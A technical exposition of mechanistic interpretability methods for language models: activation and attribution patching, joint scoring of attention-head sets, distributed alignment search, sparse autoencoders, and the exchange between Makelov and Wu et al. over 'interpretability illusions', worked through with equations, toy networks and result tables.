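The 2026 re-analysis found the same effect outside the IOI circuit, in the early MLP layers that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had described these layers mainly as a chain and had not tested them in pairs. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer therefore partly compensates for the loss of the other.

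### How often the two directions agree

We can rank all of a model's attention heads by noising and again by denoising, then compare the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
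| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, year ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, year ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement is high when the two prompts are nearly the same, as the curvature bound predicts. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small use the same model and task, so the difference between them shows how much agreement depends on the corruption. In the larger GPT-2 models, a component's rank on these tasks depends almost as much on the direction of the patch as on the component.

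Choosing similar prompts just to get better agreement would be a mistake. With swapped names, none of the four Induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, not even L5H5, which ranks second with ABC prompts. This is probably because swapping the names throughout leaves the repeated name in the same position, and these heads mostly carry information about position.

### Choosing a set without trying every combination

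The simplest way to choose a set is to patch each component once and keep the highest-ranked ones. This method misses L9H6 or L8H6, depending on the direction of the patch.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), a method from 2023, searches for a circuit by working backwards from the output and noising one connection at a time. If the output hardly changes, that connection stays noised for the rest of the search. Later tests are therefore joint interventions, which helps when connections are redundant. At an OR gate, for example, the search discards the first input it tries but must then keep the second. It still finds only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them.

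McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate ablations in a similar way. They warn that such a search ranks components by their effect in a network that is already compensating for damage. They expect some signal to remain, since compensation is usually incomplete.

Exact patching is also slow, because every patch needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient, the rate at which the score $Y$ changes as an activation $a$ changes:

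$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a Y$$

Estimating the effects of denoising requires the gradient from the corrupted run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients as in training, are enough to estimate the effect of every possible single patch. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for every head and position of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

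The formula assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. Nanda tested it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and found that it was a good approximation for the outputs of attention heads, their internal parts and most whole layers, but a bad one for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything at that position, so the change is large, and the network also rescales the stream before each layer uses it. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the token vectors, which take discrete values rather than varying smoothly.

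The approximation can miss an effect entirely. If the score is $z^2$ and a patch moves $z$ from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at 0 is 0. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then testing the top candidates with exact patching. This second step corrects false positives but can't recover a component that the approximation missed.

Attribution patching is badly suited to measuring joint effects. It estimates the effect of each change with everything else held fixed, so the estimate for a group of heads in one layer is exactly the sum of the estimates for the individual heads. Edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components this way, has the same limitation.

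### Scoring sets jointly

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) score whole sets of attention heads while they build them. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, and the model must then choose between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measure how the logit difference between the words changes when the number of Bs goes from 50 to 150, and look for the heads at the final position that cause the change.

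They give each set two scores. With $\Delta$ for the change in the intact model, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ for the change after ablating the set, and $\Gamma$ for how far patching the set moves the output towards the other condition,

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

They average recovery over both directions of patching. It penalises overshooting, so if $\Delta$ is 2 and patching moves the output by 2.6, recovery is 0.7. The search first narrows the heads down to 48 using their individual effects, then repeatedly adds the head that most improves the average of the two scores for the whole set, up to 12 heads. For comparison, the researchers also ranked heads by individual recovery and took the same number from the top. The results for Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, depend on how the symbols are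 ordered:

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Sum of both | Sum, ranking single heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2% to 7% of the effect. Joint scoring did better than ranking single heads whenever the set had more than one head, but the gain was modest, at 0.13 to 0.17 out of a possible 2. Compared with the paper's "sensitivity-only" baseline, joint scoring improved recovery but removed slightly less of the effect in the same three orderings.

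Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the comparison. It matches the number of heads but not the computation used by the search. It also doesn't separate the benefit of searching jointly from the benefit of using a better score, since the single-head ranking used recovery in one direction only. Three of the four orderings repeat a single pair of prompts, so they don't measure variation between prompts. In small pools of eight heads, 17% to 31% of the additions they tested made the score worse, so the usual mathematical guarantee for greedy search does not hold for this score. In those pools, the greedy choice still scored within 0.043 of the best set.

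A more basic weakness is that the first stage screens heads by their individual effects, so a backup head that is inactive in the intact model may never reach the joint stage. *Interpretability in the Wild* found such heads because the researchers already suspected that the Name Movers had copies and knew which group to remove.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the variable represented

If denoising a set of heads restores the behaviour, the set is sufficient only with the rest of the network running. Li and colleagues say that their recovery score doesn't establish a self-contained subnetwork. Faithfulness is a stricter test of sufficiency because researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, although the IOI study still left the MLP layers intact.

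Whether a component is necessary also depends on the model's other components. The three Name Movers normally write the answer, but removing them has little effect because other heads can supply it. A large drop in performance after ablation can also come from general disruption, so a good control ablates random heads from the same layers. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, the model was given 16 short reports and had to judge which of two states more of them supported. Its accuracy was 77%. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports themselves. The heads chosen using symbol prompts therefore matter for the judgement, but the experiment doesn't show whether they weigh the reports or just help to write "yes" and "no".

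Locating a variable raises the same difficulty. Nanda patches the residual stream between two prompts, one ending "John gave the bag to" and the other "Mary gave the bag to". The information that decides the answer stays at the second mention of the name until layers 7 and 8, then moves to the end of the sentence. Two mechanisms would produce this result. The model might detect the repeated name early and pass on the fact that it is repeated, or it might pass on the name itself and compare it with the other names later.

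Choosing source inputs more selectively can distinguish such possibilities. *Interpretability in the Wild* patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with activations from sentences that changed the signal about the repeated name's position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition heads. Sources with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore carry information about the repeated name's position, but very little about which name it is.

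Knowing what information the heads carry doesn't establish that the model follows the three-step algorithm. The study also tested passages in which an extra sentence mentions Mary again before John gives the milk away, so that both names appear twice. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary didn't have this effect, so the circuit had helped identify a real weakness. But the algorithm as stated would remove both names and leave nothing to output, while the model still ranked "Mary" higher in about 77% of cases.

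## Experiments that align an algorithm's variables with directions in activation space

Researchers studying causal abstraction usually start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, whereas those in the IOI study found the important heads first and worked out an algorithm from them. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues started with an algorithm for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their sentences contained several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", and the dataset was generated by a tree-structured algorithm that derives the answer from the parts of the two sentences. Using interchange interventions on whole vectors, they found that a model based on BERT followed parts of this algorithm, while a simpler network showed none of its structure.

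If a vector stores two variables, swapping the whole vector changes both, so the experiment cannot test them separately. Assigning each variable its own neurons within the vector avoids this problem, unless the same neurons serve several concepts.

### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

Neurons that serve several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, and a representation spread across many neurons is called distributed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trace the idea to work on neural networks in the 1980s. They illustrate the problem with a network that has only two neurons and computes $p$ AND $q$ for inputs that are 0 or 1:

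$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

$$\text{out} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

A positive output means "true". The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the other three inputs give negative outputs, so the network classifies all four inputs correctly.

Suppose we want to test an algorithm that stores $p$ and $q$ separately and then combines them. We align $p$ with the neuron $h_1$ and $q$ with the neuron $h_2$. On the base input (0, 1), $h_1$ is −0.34 and $h_2$ is 0.94. If we replace $p$ with its value from a source input where $p$ is 1, the algorithm returns "true".

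| Source input | Output after swapping $h_1$ | Output after swapping the rotated coordinate | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.26 (false) | 0.08 (true) | true |
| (1, 0) | 0.08 (true) | 0.08 (true) | true |

With the source (1, 1), swapping $h_1$ gives the wrong answer because the swap doesn't copy the 0.34 that $p$ contributes to $h_2$. With the source (1, 0), the swap omits the same 0.34 but also removes the −0.34 that $q$ contributed to $h_1$, so the two errors cancel. The neuron alignment gives the wrong answer for only one of the 16 pairs of base and source, so its IIA is 94% and a small sample could easily miss the failure.

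Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees undoes the mixing:

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = p, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = q$$

Swapping $y_1$ gives the right answer for all 16 pairs. The algorithm describes this network exactly, but we would have rejected it if we had assigned one neuron to each variable.

### Swapping part of a vector along chosen directions

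A distributed interchange intervention swaps directions instead of neurons. Let $h_b$ be the activation vector on the base input and $h_s$ the vector at the same location on the source input. The experimenter replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

The columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying by $P^\top$ gives how far the source is from the base along each direction, and multiplying by $P$ turns those distances back into changes to the neurons. The part of the base vector perpendicular to these directions stays the same.

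In the AND network, $P$ is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The activations on the source input (1, 0) differ from those on the base input (0, 1) by (1.28, −0.60), which has a component of 1 along $P$. The intervention therefore adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activations. This changes both neurons and gives (0.60, 1.28), the activations the network would compute on (1, 1).

An algorithm with several variables needs a block of directions for each one, and each block can take its values from a different source:

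$$h_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_jP_j^\top(h_{s_j} - h_b)$$

The blocks must be perpendicular to each other. Swapping one then leaves the others unchanged, so the swaps combine like hard interventions on separate variables, even if every block involves every neuron.

### Distributed alignment search

We could undo the rotation in the AND network because we knew the angle. When the directions are unknown, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them.

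1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, the variables to align, a location in the network and the number of directions for each variable.
2. They draw a base input and one or more source inputs, swap the chosen variables in the algorithm and record its answer.
3. They run the network on the same inputs, rotate the vectors at the chosen location, swap the matching blocks, rotate back and let the network finish.
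4. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The network's weights never change.
5. They measure IIA on pairs that they did not use for training.

The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives it. If $R$ is the rotation and $a$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap, the loss is

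$$-\sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \log p_R(a \mid b, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent instead of testing every possible set of neurons, which quickly becomes impractical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from 32, and Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all, at about one second each, would take 19 years. DAS took just over eight minutes. It can settle on a poor rotation, so they ran it from three random starting points and reported the best result.

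The search was restricted to rotations because they turn the activations without rescaling them. In principle the method works with any invertible function that gradient descent can train, but a good score supports weaker conclusions when the function is very flexible.

### Equality relations in a trained network

The main experiment used hierarchical equality, the pair-comparison task from the earlier example of a hand-built network. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers of ReLU neurons on this task, representing each of the four objects by a random vector. The network made no mistakes, even on vectors that were not in its training data.

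They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task. One computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another computes this only for the left pair and leaves the rest to the last step. The third stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight directions per variable, DAS reached these IIAs:

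| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality relation only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The two answers were equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. In layer 1, the network keeps the two equality relations in separate subspaces. By layer 2 it has probably begun to combine them, since both are now hard to swap separately. Alignments with individual neurons did much worse, and the best the researchers found for both relations in layer 1 scored 73%.

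This experiment included joint swaps. For the algorithm with two variables, each test randomly swapped either one variable or both, and the joint swaps took the two values from different sources. The paper reports a single score for both kinds of test, but a score of 100% means that few, if any, joint swaps failed.

The left relation's score of only 90% probably comes from the search, because if the directions for both relations work perfectly, the block for the left relation should also work perfectly by itself. A mediocre DAS score therefore doesn't prove that no better alignment exists.

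The published scores come from the training pairs, although the researchers also prepared a separate test set. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores, because a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters and the researchers trained it on 640,000 examples. DAS also found directions that raised IIA above chance in untrained networks with random weights. It did so when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, but not in small networks.

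### What an aligned subspace stores

Geiger and colleagues returned to the 2020 task with sentences that differ by one word, but gave the algorithm two variables, one for the relation between the two words and one for the presence of a negation. They fine-tuned BERT on the task and searched for both variables in the vector of the special token that BERT uses for classification. In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 directions for each variable, IIA was 100% on a mixture of single and joint swaps. This score also comes from training pairs, and it is weaker evidence than the same score in the small network because a rotation of 768 neurons has nearly 300,000 free parameters, compared with 24,000 training examples.

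Even a reliable IIA of 100% would not show what the subspace stores, because copying both words from one run to another also copies the relation between them. A subspace that holds only the words can therefore pass the test. To check, the researchers froze the learned directions and trained a second rotation inside the subspace, looking for a part that stored the identity of one word. They found one with an IIA of 98%, so BERT apparently stored the two words there and compared them in later layers. The corresponding search in the equality network, for the identity of the first object, reached an IIA of 51%. That network seems to store only whether the objects match.

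### Algorithms that describe a network on some inputs

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of directions in advance. In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions in each subspace along with the rotation, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. This made the method more practical for larger models, whose vectors have thousands of entries. Boundless DAS still looked for one algorithm that would hold for every input.

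Intermediate scores are hard to interpret under that assumption. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be a good description with some noise, or right for one kind of input and wrong for another. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found such scores in a GPT-2 small model they fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested seven algorithms, each with a single intermediate variable that was one of the numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the sum of two of them, or the total.

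DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. The scores changed gradually in between, and $X+Y$ scored highest among the partial sums. This is consistent with a model that processes its input from left to right, where $X$ is available at $Y$ but $Z$ is not. The total scored 100% in every layer because copying all three numbers also copies their sum. The researchers call this the trivial model, since it doesn't show how the network adds.

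They solved this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. Under a combined model, layer 7 might have already computed $X+Y$ for some inputs but still hold $Z$ separately for others. They measured the strength of such a hypothesis by the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm other than the trivial one, and its faithfulness by IIA. To build the groups, they tested every pair of inputs in both directions under each algorithm, then repeatedly found the largest group that any one algorithm could cover at the required IIA and assigned it to that algorithm.

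Combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at a required IIA of 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was only 80%, a single algorithm was enough to cover every input.

One limitation of these gains is that the procedure assigns inputs to groups after seeing which swaps succeed, and scores swaps only between inputs in the same group. Each algorithm also has just one variable, so the study contains no joint swaps. It can show that a layer represents $X+Y$ on some inputs, but not whether the network would respond correctly if $X+Y$ and $Z$ came from different sources.

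### Using failed swaps to improve the algorithm

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs in a similar way but use the result to work out what the algorithm is missing. They connect two inputs if swapping a variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions. Then they look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They also train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, which tests whether the division holds beyond the inputs used to make it.

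They tried this on a version of GPT-2 small they had trained to compute ($o_1$ AND $o_2$) OR $o_3$ from tokens in the prompt. They deliberately began with an algorithm with only one variable, the final answer. DAS found an early location where this variable had an IIA of about 78%. In the main bucket, $o_1$ AND $o_2$ was nearly always false, so the answer nearly always equalled $o_3$. The location evidently held $o_3$, not the final answer.

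A short calculation supports this. Suppose the location holds exactly $o_3$. Swapping it gives the wrong output only if $o_3$ is false in the source and the two inputs differ on $o_1$ AND $o_2$. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in 19% of swaps, so IIA would be 81%, close to the observed figure.

Li and colleagues added $o_1$ AND $o_2$ to the algorithm as a variable and repeated the procedure, which revealed $o_1$ as a component of that variable. They concluded that the network follows the formula as written rather than the equivalent ($o_1$ OR $o_3$) AND ($o_2$ OR $o_3$). The two formulas always give the same answer, so task accuracy could not have distinguished them.

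In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google language model, read ten short statements about people and drinks and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list. Whole-state patching at layer 15 connected only 24% of the input pairs. The main bucket contained questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had noticed this pattern by looking at the scores for each position, and the sorting procedure recovered it automatically. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by those four positions.

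The third experiment, which looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city, is less convincing. A variant of DAS designed to also preserve the city's other attributes reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs. The procedure found buckets dominated by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with IIAs of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect on the output would also score well. The important test is a pair of cities with different languages, and Li and colleagues recognise that the subspace fails there.

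All three experiments swap one variable at a time. According to the paper, most of the hypotheses studied have a single variable, and large buckets with a high IIA may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Sparse autoencoders and features found without a hypothesis

DAS needs an algorithm before it can begin, so it cannot suggest a variable that the researcher hasn't thought of. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that re-describes an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list of features $f(x)$ and then reconstructs the vector from them:

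$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few features are active for any input. The features often correspond to recognisable concepts. In the experiment with ten statements, a classifier that used such features chose inputs with an IIA of 98%, compared with 90% for the rule based on position. The features contained information about where the hypothesis failed that position alone did not.

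However, they have done worse at swapping a particular variable than directions trained for that purpose. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) compares several methods on multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the correct option. The scores below are IIAs averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| What the intervention swaps | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
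|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 33% (33%) | 33% (33%) |
| The whole vector | 44% (77%) | 46% (68%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51% (65%) | 58% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (84%) | 66% (73%) |
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% (93%) | 77% (91%) |
| Directions learned by the authors' method | 76% (92%) | 80% (91%) |

The features did worse than ordinary neurons on this variable. The comparison also used supervision, because a trained mask selected which features and neurons to swap. Researchers can get candidate units from an autoencoder without a hypothesis, but they still need one to decide which units to swap and predict the effect.

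### Learning from the model's own answers

Muratore and Mathis propose a method that also learns directions by gradient descent but does not require a complete algorithm. The researcher writes a short "semantic program" that lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how the answer should change after a swap. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the four option labels, and the rule is that the model should choose the option in the base question that has the same position as its choice in the source question. If the model would choose the fourth option in the source, it should choose the fourth option in the base after the swap, whatever label that option has.

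The researchers use the model's own output as the training target. They record how the model divides its probability among the four options in the source question, then train the subspace so that the swap reproduces that division in the base question. They pair questions at random and don't need to know the correct answers, whereas DAS normally trains on selected pairs for which an algorithm has calculated the right answer.

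The small differences between the two methods in the table partly reflect how long each was trained and on how much data. When both were trained for the same number of steps and on the same number of examples, at one location in Gemma, DAS scored 91.7% and the new method scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how it treated probability outside the listed answers. The new method saves work but does not find clearly better directions. On a benchmark about the attributes of cities, where the model's probabilities were often spread over many answers, it scored lower than DAS for all six combinations of model and attribute.

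The new method has a clearer advantage when the model makes mistakes. Gemma answered about 80% of a set of school science questions correctly. The researchers trained one subspace on Gemma's own probabilities and another on the correct answers, then tested both on 111 pairs where Gemma got the source question wrong. After the swap, Gemma gave the source's wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the first subspace and 72.1% with the second. An interchange intervention should transfer what the model computed, so training on correct answers fits the subspace to a slightly different target from the one the test measures.

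The same subspace can also change an answer without a source input. A small component, trained together with the subspace, calculates how far to move the activations towards a requested option. This method produced the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out tests on the multiple-choice task, compared with 81.7% when the same kind of component was added to a subspace that DAS had already learned.

Muratore and Mathis swap one variable at a time, but one of their results suggests that this is not enough. They trained directions on questions with lettered options and tested them on questions with numbered ones. When the source had numbers and the base had letters, the model switched to the option in the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base had numbers, it did so in only 45% to 49%, although it answers numbered questions correctly 95% of the time. The model must therefore also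 use information outside the subspace to answer numbered questions. To find out how that information combines with what the subspace carries, an experimenter would have to locate it and set both in the same run.

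## Whether learned subspaces reveal an effect or create it

DAS trains a direction until swapping the activation's value along it produces the desired output. A successful swap may mean that the network stores the variable along that direction, or that training found a direction that changes the output in a way no ordinary input does. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed how the second case arises and called it an interpretability illusion.

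### A direction that combines two inactive ones

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the rest of the network reads only the second. The activations are (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the base input, so they differ only in the first neuron, which cannot affect the output. Replacing the whole base vector with the source vector gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

Suppose we now swap only the component along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source differs from the base by $(2, 0)$, which has a component of $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\cdot(1,1)/\sqrt{2} = (1,1)$ to the base activations. They become $(0, 1)$, and the output rises to 1.

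Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected, because no value along it changes the output. The second neuron's direction is dormant, meaning that values that occur on real inputs leave the output almost unchanged, but other values can change it a lot. In this example, swapping activations along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but swapping them along the sum of the two turns variation along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one. Swapping along a direction at angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected one changes the second neuron by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will mix the two directions equally.

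MLP layers have many such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and compresses them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are therefore causally disconnected from the layer's output.

### The experiment on indirect objects

In the IOI circuit, S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this signal in each of two places between these two groups of heads: the residual stream after layer 8, and the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which *Interpretability in the Wild* had found to contribute little.

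They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much of the logit difference the patch removed. A figure above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
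| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the learned direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, as expected if the rest of the direction is dormant. Subspaces with 100 dimensions behaved similarly, and patching the one in the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference.

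To test whether the MLP's computation mattered, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so this is their best evidence that the effect depends on the layer's position rather than on what it computes. They expect the same result for any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Its hidden activations will vary with the signal because it reads the same stream, and some combination of them can write the signal back.

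Makelov and colleagues regard the residual direction as a success. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later component, so they counted only the 192 dimensions that the three Name Movers use to decide where to attend as connected. Removing the rest of the direction barely weakened its effect. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the circuit. They therefore recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking how other components write to and read from the subspace it finds.

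### Factual recall and rank-one editing

The second experiment used pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP layer, and patching it changed the model's answer from one city to the other. Patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect, and so did patching the direction without its disconnected part.

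This result helps to explain a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME can edit a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, replaces a fact by changing an MLP's output matrix $W$ to $W + ab^\top$. This rank-one edit adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the layer's output for hidden activations $x$.

A patch along a direction $v$ also adds a multiple of one fixed vector, $Wv$, to the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues fitted a slightly more general intervention to each ROME edit. It subtracts $(v^\top x)\,v$ from the hidden activations $x$ and lets $v$ have any length. The intervention closely matched the edit in layers 20 to 35. After they removed the disconnected part of $v$, the intervention closed less than 0.1% of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 1. They also proved that for every patch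 along one direction in an MLP, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token.

An edit is supposed to change the model, so it is fine for it to use a dormant direction. But a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their first argument concerns a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which turns a number $x$ into the activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the faithful direction and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ as the illusory one. If $x$ is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source, replacing the base activations' component along either direction with the source's changes the output from 1 to 5.

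The output depends on the activations only along (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of the third neuron's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test for illusions would therefore reject the third neuron's direction, which the test's inventors consider faithful.

But the 1.8 comes from using the connected part at its reduced length, whereas patching a subspace requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the vector, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. Rescaling actually removes the discrepancy, because the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. However, the connected part of the illusory direction also points along (0, 2, 1), so it gives 5 as well when rescaled. Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than the faithful one, at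 2.6 against 1.8. The test therefore cannot distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling.

It can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where the connected part of the MLP's hidden space has 768 dimensions instead of one. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not in itself a defect. Inputs change activations in ways that later layers ignore, and a faithful direction can include some of that variation. But this argument does not explain the comparison with the whole MLP. Swapping the toy network's whole hidden vector gives 5, while swapping the whole MLP in GPT-2 small does almost nothing.

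Their second argument is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task about 91% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also distrust the logit measure, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. The measured effect was much larger than in that example. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

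Wu and colleagues' own repetition of the experiment also shows why a low IIA is weak evidence against a single component. When they trained a direction in only head 6 of layer 8, the S-Inhibition head with the largest noising effect, IIA was 0%. By the standard they apply to the MLP, this head would carry nothing either. IIA stayed below 20% for heads 6 and 10 together, but reached about 48% for the output of the whole attention layer.

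Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. The experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction could succeed by always producing the source's answer, without locating a variable. The experiment still supports the conclusion about ROME, because ROME also fits each edit to a single fact.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other. The patching results alone cannot rule this out. For example, suppose the activations are (−1, −1) on the base input and (1, 1) on the source, and the network outputs the second minus the first. Swapping only the second neuron raises the output by 2, swapping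 only the first lowers it by 2, and swapping both changes nothing. Apart from scale, this is the earlier two-neuron example rotated by 45 degrees.

Choosing between the two descriptions therefore requires other evidence. Makelov and colleagues argue that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably uncommon. The experiment with random weights supports them, because we would not expect random MLPs to regularly contain a meaningful pair of opposing signals.

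### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole component into a general measurement. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation vector at a location without any training, so they use its effect as the reference for what the network itself produces there. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds this reference.

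Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature in the later layers, swapping a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole vector. Swapping part of the vector therefore has a larger effect than swapping all of it exactly when the effects of the remaining parts sum to a negative number.

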